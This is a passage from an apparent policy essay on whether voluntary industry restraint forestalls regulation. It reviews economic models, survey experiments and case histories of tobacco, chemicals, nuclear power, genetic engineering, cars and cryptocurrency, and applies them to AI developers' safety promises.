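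This argument fails if voluntary action damages the public's case, perhaps by convincing legislators that the problem has gone away. Suppose each voluntary unit lowered the outcome of a fight by half a unit instead of raising it. At *F* = 40, the firms could then deter the public by offering only 1⅓ units. The public would end up with about 13, compared with 20 if the firms had done nothing. Maxwell and colleagues rule this out by assuming that lobbying by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works, an assumption that would have to be tested for each industry.

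Even when both sides gain from voluntary restraint compared with what politics would have produced, the result may be poor for society. In the model, politics produces weaker rules than the public interest requires, because a large public is harder to organise than a few firms, and voluntary restraint may be weaker still.

The most important assumption for AI is that the restraint is binding. According to a note in the paper, restraint that isn't binding has no strategic effect. In the paper's examples, a firm could bind itself by building a cleaner process into its factory, selling an environmental group the right to decide how the firm logs a forest, or tying its image so closely to clean production that it can't go back.

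Suppose the firms in the example can withdraw their offer of 4 once the public has accepted it and given up the chance to fight. A trusting public ends up with nothing, when it could have had 20 by fighting. A public that foresees the withdrawal fights at once, so it gets 20 and the firms pay 58. Firms that intended to keep their word would suffer too, because nobody could tell them from the others. They would therefore have reason to want a way to bind themselves to the offer.

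Firms have to offer more to deter a law when the public partly doubts their promise. If the public sees a one-in-four chance that the firms will drop the promise, and expects a law to make its whole result binding, the firms have to offer 8 instead of 4. If the public sees a one-in-two chance, no offer is large enough.

A non-binding promise can still last if the public can organise again. If people notice a withdrawal and can fight again at a cost of 40, the firms will keep their promise, since 32 is less than 58. But they now need only as much restraint as the current threat requires. If attention fades and the cost of organising rises to 50, a level of 2 is enough, and at 60 they can drop the promise. The model therefore gives an economic reason why companies may let non-binding promises lapse when pressure falls, as the DILC model suggests.

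Developers can withdraw most AI promises, since they can revise their own safety frameworks. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are in use, describes AI self-regulation as resting on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies, with no government enforcement. A contract can bind a developer, and so can its reputation if losing it would do enough harm. The study also rates several verification methods as unworkable under pure self-regulation, because they need an independent body that outsiders trust. Without such a body, the public may not find out that a developer has withdrawn a promise, and so can't threaten to renew its pressure if that happens.

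### Toxic releases, 1987 to 1992

American manufacturers had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, starting with figures for 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency first published the data in June 1989. Total releases of the 17 chemicals that Maxwell and colleagues studied fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no rule limited them. Maxwell and colleagues attribute the fall to the threat of regulation, which grew because publication made it easier for people to learn about local pollution.

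They tested this by comparing states. They measured the threat mainly by the number of members per thousand residents in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They compared this with releases per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries responsible for most of the pollution. Because pollution might itself affect who joins a conservation group or where such people choose to live, they first predicted each state's membership from characteristics such as education and voting, and used the prediction in place of the actual figure.

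One more member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate about 5% below the average. This effect is modest, since the average state had 2.2 members per thousand. Release rates also fell by about 9% of the average each year for reasons that membership doesn't explain. Over the whole period, states with more members and states that started out dirtier made larger cuts. Rates converged everywhere except Montana, where the authors suspect that organising remained too difficult for the public to pose a threat.

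The pattern matches the model's prediction, but other explanations fit it too. There are no figures from before 1987, so nobody can say how fast releases were already falling. The method also works only if education and voting affect pollution solely through conservation membership, and well-educated states may have cleaner factories for other reasons. Managers may also have cut releases to reassure shareholders rather than because they feared a law. Maxwell and colleagues cite one study that found share prices fell when the data came out, and another that found the companies whose shares fell most later cut their releases more than their industry peers did.

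In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut releases of 17 chemicals from their 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The programme carried no penalty for refusing. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that companies had to report. Companies may have seen the programme as a sign that a law was coming, but it also offered them good publicity and some technical help.

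### Do voluntary programmes reduce demand for a law?

The model assumes that people want a law less once companies have acted. Researchers can test this directly by telling some people about a voluntary programme and asking whether they still want the government to step in.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports such experiments with voters, activists and government officials on six environmental issues, including overfishing of bluefin tuna, plastic packaging and insecticides that harm bees. Participants first said whether they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink. They then read that either all companies or only half of them had agreed to a voluntary programme, which was either ambitious (containers with 70% recycled content) or modest (30%). Finally, they said again whether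 they supported the strict measure.

The activists included 2,374 people linked to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. On a scale from 0 to 100, their support for government action fell by about 20 points after an ambitious industry-wide programme and by 13 to 16 points after a modest one. When only half the companies took part, it fell by 3 points or less. A group of 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition responded similarly. Among 923 officials, an industry-wide programme reduced support by 11 or 12 points if ambitious and 7 to 10 if modest. Among 1,708 American adults, participation again mattered more than ambition, and in follow-up experiments in 2018 the public did not distinguish between ambitious and modest programmes.

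In a further experiment with 608 officials, Malhotra and colleagues varied the share of companies that took part. Support for regulation fell by 12 to 16 points when every company joined, by 7 to 11 points when 95% did, and by 4 points or less when half did. A few holdouts can therefore undo much of the benefit, so an industry has good reason to press its last members to sign.

Malhotra (2019) summarises this work and reports simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% after a modest industry-wide programme and 4% after an ambitious one. An industry can therefore get most of the political benefit from a modest programme, as long as every company takes part.

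The design of these experiments limits what we can conclude about real promises. Participants had to suppose that the companies "take these steps", so they had no reason to doubt that the companies would. In the model's terms, the experiments test binding restraint. Most of the laws were also severe, and someone who no longer supports a ban may still want a milder rule. Fewer than one in ten of the invited officials replied, and about three quarters or more of those who did worked in local government, so the results are weak evidence about members of Congress. Asking the same question twice did little in itself to change people's answers. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the issues, with about 2,000 people each, and got similar results from participants who had answered only once.

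Other researchers have found the opposite effect. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies of how people respond when companies adopt a politically disputed practice, such as using cage-free eggs. People might conclude that the private sector is handling the problem, or they might notice for the first time a problem that needs a law. Dana and Nadler found that announcing such a change can increase support for legislation, though the effect depends on a person's politics. A later review, evidently referring to this result, describes a moderate increase, mainly among conservatives.

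That review comes from *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023), which also reports two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. The experiments used real companies and publicity material. Telling people about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for a law requiring deposits on bottles. The information improved Coca-Cola's image, but made the company no more persuasive when it took a position on the law. Information about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100.

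The Walmart experiment also suggests why the effects are small. Participants who read about the company's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which reduced their support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose one, which raised their support and largely offset the reduction.

Kim and colleagues also tried to reproduce the earlier finding about whole industries, using the insecticide issue, on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect. They found no effect in the full sample, and support fell by less than 2 points among participants who had taken in the information. This is strong evidence against the large effects, because they had registered their plans in advance and chosen conditions in which opinions should have been easy to move. Public opinion is probably a weaker route to forestalling than the first experiments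 suggested. The results leave open whether promises influence the officials and activists who deal with companies directly, and they don't weaken Malhotra and colleagues' evidence on those groups.

Even if voluntary promises reduce public demand for a law, exposing weak ones may do little to restore it. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) tested this with 2,112 Swiss voters. Some read about voluntary efforts by retailers to reduce plastic waste or by car importers to sell more electric vehicles. Others read the same text followed by an accusation that the efforts were greenwashing, meaning that they misled people about their environmental value. The accusation lowered people's opinion of self-regulation but hardly increased their support for new laws. Critics who show that a promise is empty may therefore need an organised campaign to get a law passed.

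### What is known about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether promises by AI developers reduce demand for an AI law. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) came closest in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveying 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and chose one from each pair. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each affected people's choices.

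In the study, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Government authority had an advantage of only about 3 points over self-regulation. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. These results measure opinions of self-regulation in the abstract. Participants weren't told that developers had made a promise, so the results can't show whether a promise would affect their opinions.

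American polls that ask about the choice directly find a much wider gap. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters prefer required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, which is a reason for some caution about its framing. The difference in method also matters, because people can have a clear preference when a question isolates one feature, yet give that feature little weight when they have to consider others too.

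Americans already distrust the companies. In August 2023, weeks after leading developers made voluntary commitments at the White House, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters in another poll for the institute did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43% of adults thought the rules AI companies propose are designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they are designed mainly to protect the public, and a third weren't sure. Promises have therefore probably not satisfied most people, but without a comparison group, these polls don't show how much stronger demand for a law would have been without the promises.

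It isn't clear that winning trust would help developers much. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that people who trust the AI industry will support regulation less, just as earlier research found that people who trusted the fuel industry were less supportive of rules on gasoline. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI.

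A good experiment on AI would use real commitments. It would tell some participants that every major developer had signed, and others that one had refused. It would also tell some that companies can change their commitments at any time, a condition that the environmental experiments left out and that matters most for a safety framework.

### Other reasons for restraint

A company may also restrain itself because it wants a law. It can gain from a rule that costs its competitors more than it costs the company itself, and economists call pushing for such a rule "raising rivals' costs." Suppose mandatory safety tests would cost a leading developer $5 million and a smaller rival $20 million, and the rival then lost business worth $8 million to the leader. The leader would gain $3 million overall. Dana and Nadler cite work by the economist Vincenzo Denicolò on companies that exceed legal requirements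 to bring on tougher ones. By meeting a high standard, such a company shows officials that others could meet it too.

Maxwell and colleagues exclude this motive by assuming that all firms are identical and no new ones can enter, so a stricter rule burdens every firm equally. AI developers differ greatly in size and in how much they already spend on safety, so the motive can't be ruled out for them. But a company can use a stricter rule to burden its rivals only if the rule applies to them. A law that covers only the largest developers can't burden a small start-up, though it may still hurt one large developer more than another.

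Such restraint can also backfire on companies that only wanted to avoid a law. Dana and Nadler note that regulators sometimes demand more from a company that has gone beyond its obligations, because it has shown that it can do more.

Reputation is a more familiar motive. Maxwell and colleagues mention that self-regulation may reassure customers about a product's quality and make employees more satisfied at work. Malhotra is sceptical about customers, citing evidence that they care about price but not much about corporate responsibility. Business partners and investors may matter more. *Ethical AI development* (2022), a study of AI start-ups, found that 58% had adopted a set of AI principles. Start-ups were more likely to have done so if they shared data with large technology companies, had institutional investors or were affected by privacy regulation. Those with data-sharing partners and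 experience of the EU's privacy law were also more likely to have followed their principles at some cost, for example by discarding training data or turning down business. These are correlations, and start-ups have less market power than frontier developers, but the findings suggest that some restraint comes from partners' demands and from laws already in force.

Those laws include the general rules on negligence, which can make a company pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. A record of precautions may help its defence. Maxwell and colleagues cite a finding that American courts often treat polluters more leniently if they have set up their own audit and compliance programmes. A company with this motive has reason to document its precautions carefully even when no new law is expected, and to avoid promising more than it will do, since a broken promise could become evidence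 against it.

Finally, the people who run a company may believe that its product is dangerous. In late 2024, MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported that Anthropic had published a list of its voluntary commitments and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told a meeting of AI safety experts that mandatory testing of powerful systems would be needed within a year or so. A company that calls for a binding law is probably not trying to prevent one, unless it expects a stricter law otherwise. It could be acting on sincere belief or trying to burden its rivals. How much the rule would burden the company itself, and whether it keeps a burdensome precaution that it could drop without anyone noticing, help to distinguish these motives.

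## What did earlier industries do before they were regulated, and what followed?

In the economic model, voluntary restraint benefits the public only if companies can't easily abandon it. Among earlier industries, nuclear power's promises were backed by a federal regulator, the chemical industry's by peer pressure, and tobacco's by very little. These industries also acted at different stages, from before the first public complaint to well after the first law.

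### Tobacco: paying for doubt

American cigarette makers acted when the public was becoming worried but legislators were not yet involved, which is phase 2 of the DILC model. Two surgeons had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published confirmation of the link in 1950. In 1954, the heads of the largest tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to support science instead of shunning it, because funding research would let them amplify the sceptics.

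In January 1954, US tobacco companies announced a joint research committee in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The companies called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to help pay for research and to cooperate with public health officials, but maintained that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer.

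Cigarette companies also sold filters as a technical answer to the health scare. Advertisements in the 1950s promoted a "miracle tip" and implied that doctors approved, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001), and smokers came to see filtered and low-tar brands as safer. Under the DILC model, companies make small product improvements at this stage, but filters did more for the image of cigarettes than for smokers' health.

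In 1964, the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then proposed compulsory warnings on packs and in advertisements. In April, the companies made their next promise, an advertising code that barred unproven health claims and advertisements aimed at people under 21. An administrator, the former New Jersey governor Robert Meyner, could fine them up to $100,000. The code was stricter on paper than most voluntary codes, but the companies paid for its administration and could withdraw from it.

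Congress passed a law the next year that required a warning on packs but stopped the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until 1969. It also stopped states from adding their own warnings. The companies therefore faced a weaker rule than the FTC had planned. A second law, passed in 1970, banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. A 1998 legal settlement with the states restricted marketing further but still allowed it through many channels. The industry's advertising spending rose by 22% the following year, to $8.24 billion, according to *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China*.

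The evidence about the tobacco companies' intentions is unusually strong, because whistleblowers and lawsuits made their internal documents public. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* describes how the companies knew of the dangers of smoking and hid them. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in a racketeering case and ordered them to publish corrections. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* dates the first corrections on television and in major newspapers to November 2017, which was almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

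It is harder to say how much of the delay the companies caused, because smoking was popular and legislators from tobacco-growing states would have defended the crop anyway. The documents do show what the companies wanted from voluntary codes. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* reports that industry planners there discussed which marketing practices they could give up, preferably voluntarily, to "put the matter to bed" for many years. In India, the industry promoted its own advertising code before the health ministry introduced a bill in 1994. It then rejected stricter rules proposed by the country's advertising standards body, including a ban on celebrity testimonials, according to *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*.

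### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The chemical industry acted at a later stage, after one law and before another. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1986, Congress required American factories to report their toxic releases. The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. A year later, Congress tightened the Clean Air Act, adding limits on hazardous pollutants and rules on preventing accidents.

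Every member of the association had to join Responsible Care. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by the end of the 1990s it had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

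King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members polluted less. They used federal data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below their estimate for a typical plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same branch. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. In the simpler of two analyses, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The other analysis tested whether companies changed after joining or leaving and found no significant effect, but few companies joined or left, so there was little data to test. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had not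 helped, but were more cautious about saying that it had done harm.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have pointed to a real improvement under Responsible Care, even though its members had improved no faster than other companies. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

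In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join a self-regulation program. They looked for influences on membership that would not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. For example, according to an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey may make the whole company more likely to join, but it does not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits.

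Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel between three and four years of progress. The estimate depends on the assumption that a company's plants don't learn from each other. If improvements at a plant in New Jersey spread to one in Louisiana, the method couldn't separate their effect from that of membership.

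Membership seems to have done more to prevent accidents. Estimates for the same years range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the statistical method. The difference may exist because an explosion costs the company money and makes the news, while routine emissions cost it little and go largely unnoticed.

Critics had long said that the programme needed outside inspectors, and from 2005 the association made independent certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on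 accidents either. This may be because the codes required companies to have measures such as a waste reduction programme, and an inspector can confirm that one exists even if it achieves very little.

Responsible Care helped the chemical industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) examined 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how other chemical companies' share prices changed over the next five days. The damage to other companies grew after Bhopal and shrank once Responsible Care began. Accidents at member companies also did less harm to the rest of the industry.

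Members had given thousands of plant tours, and the association had spent millions of dollars on advertising. Investors may also have worried less because memories of Bhopal faded or the 1990 law took effect, so the programme may not be the only reason. But a programme that calms investors without reducing pollution gives the industry much of what it wanted at little cost.

How far Responsible Care forestalled regulation is uncertain. Michael Givel, cited in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft, used the association's confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off new rules. If that was its aim, it did not prevent the 1990 amendments, which Congress passed a year after the programme began.

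### Nuclear power: peer inspection backed by a regulator

American nuclear power companies already had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. In response, by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. These inspections added to existing regulation while the government was deciding how much stricter to be.

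Teams from INPO, which include staff from other companies, spend about two weeks at a plant. They watch people work, review records and grade the plant. The reports are confidential, but chief executives have learned one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and a poor grade can raise a company's insurance costs. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the system for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it highly successful.

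The book's title comes from INPO's founding chairman. After Three Mile Island, he said, the companies realised that an event at any plant would affect them all: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." This sense of shared danger was realistic, since Barnett and King cite research showing that shares in electricity companies as a group lost value after the accident.

Shared exposure gave the companies a reason to inspect one another. They also had advantages over the chemical industry, because there were fewer of them and regulation limited competition between them. A company therefore lost little by showing a neighbour how to run a reactor more safely. Rees also emphasised the regulator's role, describing the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which carried out inspections and in one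 case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could reinforce each other. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the NRC closed it after finding that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure achieved much more once the plant was shut and losing money. INPO sharply criticised the owner's senior managers, and the company's president and chief executive both left in 1988.

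The evidence for INPO's success is detailed, but it can't show how much INPO contributed. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s, but the NRC was also imposing new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans. And because every company with a reactor joined INPO, researchers have no non-members to compare them with. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about most self-regulation in concentrated industries.

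The system also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

### Genetic engineering: a pause, then a request for rules

Genetic engineers acted earliest. In July 1974, soon after researchers had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, though the public had not demanded it. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from tumour-causing viruses. The DILC model predicts that an industry will neglect a problem at this stage, but the people who called for the pause were mostly university researchers with no products to defend.

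About 150 people, mainly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed labs and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The most dangerous experiments stayed on hold. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines.

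Scientists had a strong reason to comply with the guidelines because the NIH could cut off their funding. It took grants away from Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried gene therapy on two patients in 1980 without the required approval. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but companies generally agreed to follow them.

Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to everyone, but passed none. Scientists had lobbied against them, and new research suggested that the risks were lower than Berg's committee had feared. That research also led the NIH to gradually relax its guidelines. The pause may have helped prevent a law, but the new evidence about the risks also helped.

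No known outbreak has come from this research, but that is weak evidence that the precautions worked, because the danger may have been small anyway. Better evidence is that the scientists stopped when asked and resumed under rules that a funding agency could enforce. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

Companies took a more prominent role in the next decade. In late 1986, four executives from Monsanto, the leading developer of genetically modified crops, visited Vice President George Bush and asked for regulation, as *The New York Times* reported in 2001. The company had no such crops on the market and hoped government approval would reassure the public. The White House had published a framework that June dividing biotechnology among three agencies under existing laws, so Monsanto was trying to influence how officials would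 apply a system that was still taking shape.

The executives' request does not fit the DILC model, in which companies argue that they don't need rules. But Monsanto's support for regulation did not last. According to the *Times*, the company later wanted to bring its products to market faster, and the government accommodated it. Under a policy the Food and Drug Administration announced in 1992, companies could sell most foods from modified crops without special approval, and consulting the agency was voluntary.

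This account relies largely on participants' recollections. Monsanto got the light American rules it wanted, but not the public confidence it had hoped regulation would bring, at least abroad. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004.

### Cars: changing the product while fighting the rules

American carmakers denied for decades that the design of their cars affected how many people died in them. They reluctantly changed their position in the mid-1960s under pressure from the public and politicians, and in 1966 Congress passed a law that let the federal government set safety standards. Geels and Penna found that the industry made comprehensive changes to its technology, beliefs and mission only in the late 1980s, once buyers wanted safer cars.

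Federal regulators first proposed requiring automatic crash protection, such as airbags, in 1969. General Motors knew how to make airbags and sold about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s, but carmakers fought the requirement in court and at the White House. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the late 1990s.

In 1998 the European carmakers' trade association voluntarily promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. Emissions fell, but the average new car sold in the EU still emitted more than 150 grams in 2008, and the EU adopted binding limits the following year. The promise could only delay a law, because its target was specific enough for everyone to see that the industry had missed it.

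Penna and Geels concluded that American carmakers had moved only slowly towards low-carbon technology by 2012, and had not fully committed to it because pressure on them had weakened. *The temporal evolution of resistance strategies during low-carbon transitions* (Geels, Smith Stegen and colleagues, 2026) compares the conduct of the car industries in the United States, Germany and Japan from 1990 to 2025 with a version of the five-phase model. It draws on company reports, government documents, news coverage and earlier research.

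American carmakers resisted strongly and openly from the early 1990s. German carmakers resisted more over time, mostly through lobbying and consultation. Japanese carmakers hardly resisted at first because they had turned to hybrids, but they later strongly opposed the shift to fully electric cars.

In all three countries, carmakers went on resisting after they had begun to invest heavily in electric models and battery plants, but they now opposed the speed of the shift to electric cars rather than the shift itself. Geels and colleagues explain that each year's delay in a target saves companies money, even if they accept where the industry is heading.

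In the revised Dialectic Issue LifeCycle (DILC) model, companies stop resisting regulation only in phase 5. A company's investment in a safer product is therefore poor evidence that it has stopped lobbying against rules that would require one.

Geels and colleagues stretch the idea of resistance by counting requests for grants and tariffs as part of it. A company that asks for help to build a battery factory may want to speed up the transition. Some of the industry's warnings about the pace of the transition also had a basis. The electric share of new car sales in Germany rose from 3% in 2019 to 31% in 2022, then fell to 19% by 2024 after a court decision ended subsidies. The study gives more detail on what carmakers did than on how far their actions slowed the transition.

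### Cryptocurrency: spending on elections

Cryptocurrency companies and regulators disagreed about whether existing law already applied to the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held that decades-old investment laws covered most digital tokens, and in 2023 it sued Coinbase, the largest American exchange. The companies wanted Congress to write new rules instead. It was a bad time to ask, because the exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022 and its customers had lost billions of dollars.

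Cryptocurrency companies responded mainly by spending money on elections. Fairshake, a super PAC funded mostly by Coinbase and two other companies, spent more than $130 million with its affiliates on the 2024 congressional elections. About $40 million of this went toward defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had criticized the industry. Most of the advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency.

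Brown lost his Senate race. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, and in July President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency. It covers stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The law requires issuers to hold a dollar in safe assets for every dollar of tokens, but the industry had campaigned for it because it would make stablecoins respectable. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, says AI donors are following the crypto industry's model of political spending.

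The timing suggests that the money worked, but doesn't prove it. Trump, who had courted the industry, carried Ohio by 11 points, so Brown might have lost anyway. The GENIUS Act passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30, with support from senators whom Fairshake had not helped to elect. Some of them may have wanted to avoid becoming Fairshake's next target, but their votes aren't evidence of that. It is too early to know whether the law protects customers, because stablecoins have not been through a financial crisis since it passed.

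### What separated restraint that worked from restraint that delayed

Cryptocurrency companies relied on elections more than on promises of restraint. The other industries all made promises, and these differed in who checked them and what happened to a company that broke them:

| Voluntary measure | Who checked | Penalty for failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette advertising code, 1964 | An administrator paid by the industry | Fines, but companies could leave | A law weaker than the rule regulators had planned |
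| Responsible Care, 1989 | Companies themselves; outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion, which the association did not use in the first decade | No measurable cut in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| INPO, 1979 | Staff from other plants | Higher insurance costs, peer pressure, referral to the NRC | Safer plants, though the NRC shares the credit |
| Genetic engineering guidelines, 1976 | NIH and local committees | Loss of federal grants | Research resumed; no known outbreak |
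| European carmakers' emissions promise, 1998 | Public authorities, using official test data | The threat of a law | A missed target, then binding limits |

Andrew King, who worked on two of the chemical industry studies, says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to face a threat from government or campaigners, have someone impartial to check compliance, and provide a forum for revising the rules. King and Lenox argued that "informed outsiders" should both check compliance and impose penalties. A trade association has mixed loyalties, and antitrust law often limits how far it can punish its members.

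The certification results suggest that outside inspection works only if it measures the harm the public cares about and someone acts on the findings. INPO and the NIH guidelines met the second condition because a government body could close a plant or withdraw a grant. Responsible Care had certifiers from 2005, but nobody with comparable power backed its codes.

Where harm comes from accidents, as in nuclear power, one company's accident can hurt the whole industry, so every company gains when its competitors become more careful. Cigarettes harm people in normal use, so no cigarette maker could protect the industry by being more careful than the rest. Instead, the companies shared an interest in hiding the danger. Responsible Care fits this pattern, since it appears to have reduced accidents but not routine pollution.

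Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that shared exposure also tempts companies to leave self-regulation to others, because the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry instead of the company responsible. *Policing pollution*, the Criminology Research Council's Australian study of Responsible Care, suggests that most companies may comply voluntarily only if the rest are forced to. According to *Voluntary Codes*, chemical companies in many countries could belong to the trade association without joining Responsible Care.

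A voluntary programme may look useless when its members are compared with non-members, because the threat of a law can lead both groups to improve. EPA (2016) makes this point in a review of federal voluntary programmes, whose results it calls mixed. Studies of Responsible Care could therefore miss some of the improvement the threat caused, though they would still be right that joining added nothing.

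The most successful cases, INPO and the NIH guidelines, both also worked alongside a government body that already had the power to impose serious penalties. They are good evidence that an industry or profession can help to regulate itself when such a body exists, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without one.

### Which industries get studied

These cases are not a random sample. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public and government think lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe. Researchers then choose among those industries. Barnett and King needed one that had suffered a major crisis and set up a programme in response, and Geels and colleagues chose carmakers partly because they had begun to mass-produce electric cars after years of resistance. The case studies are therefore better evidence of how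 industries behave in trouble than of how often they get into it.

An industry that fixed a problem before anyone complained, or hid one successfully, would leave little for historians to study. Missing the first kind of case makes companies look worse than they are and missing the second makes them look better, so nobody can say whether the overall record is biased for or against companies.

The sugar industry founded a research body in 1943 to support its position, 11 years before the tobacco companies did the same, but this nearly escaped attention. In 1954 the tobacco companies' committee hired that body's first scientific director. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reconstructs the history from internal documents. Cigarette makers have a much worse reputation, partly because lawsuits forced them to open their files. When no court has forced a company to do this, outsiders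 may not be able to tell whether it adopted a voluntary code to prevent a law or to prevent harm.

The choice of comparison also affects the conclusion, because someone who compares a new industry with tobacco will expect deception and someone who compares it with Asilomar will expect responsible experts. It is more informative to ask which conditions the new industry shares with each case, especially whether its products do harm in normal use or only when something goes wrong, who can inspect them, and whether anyone can make a company stop.

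## What stage has AI regulation reached?

To compare AI developers fairly with carmakers or chemical companies, we have to look at them at the same stage. To avoid circular reasoning, we have to judge which phase of the DILC model AI has reached by public pressure alone, not by developers' promises or denials.

### Signs of each phase

- Phase 1: Researchers and campaigners publish warnings, but few other people worry and officials do little more than commission reports.
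- Phase 2: Polls show rising worry, campaigners organise open letters or protests, and governments respond with summits, principles or advisory committees.
- Phase 3: Legislative committees hold formal hearings, members draft bills and agencies investigate.
- Phase 4: Senior politicians negotiate a law that would impose real costs on companies, or a legislature passes one and an agency begins to enforce it.
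- Phase 5: Customers, taxes or standards make the safer product the more profitable one.

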